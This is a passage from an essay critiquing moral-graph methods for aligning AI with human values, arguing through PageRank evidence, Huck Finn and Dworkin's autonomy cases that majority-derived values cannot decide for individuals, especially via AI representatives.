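The evidence that the graph finds expertise is also rather weak. The researchers treated women who had considered an abortion as experts on abortion, and found 60 interviews with participants who mentioned that experience. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. But it came up in only 22 percent of those interviews, or about 13. The rest of these participants expressed other values, so the experience did not lead them all to the same answer.

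A majority can be wrong even when its members reflect carefully. Suppose GPT-4 had written a story for Huck's neighbours about a boy who outgrows his soft feelings for a runaway and learns to respect other people's property. Most of them would probably have said he had become wiser. The graph would have recorded their agreement accurately, and PageRank would have carried it into the ranking. Klingefjord and colleagues expect real conflicts of power to appear as loops in the graph, and suggest using separate models or a vote in those cases. But no loop appears if the sample leaves out the people on one side of the conflict.

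If the majority is right that the calm feed reflects wiser values, the four who endorse the lively one have a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't follow that anyone may decide for them. Dworkin's smoker accepts that he would be better off not smoking, and he is still entitled to smoke. If a person's own judgement about what is best doesn't remove his right to choose otherwise, it is hard to see how a stranger's could. If the club has to pick one feed, the six prevail because the members agreed to decide by majority, and they would prevail even if they were less wise.

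This matters more as machines begin to act on such judgements. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could use moral graphs to negotiate for the public in new situations, when events move too fast for a poll. They want these representatives to give reasons that people can check afterwards, which would help. But the representatives would still infer decisions from people's values and count them as decisions those people had made. Dworkin said nobody could do this for Margo in the name of her autonomy, and the representatives would do it for millions of people.
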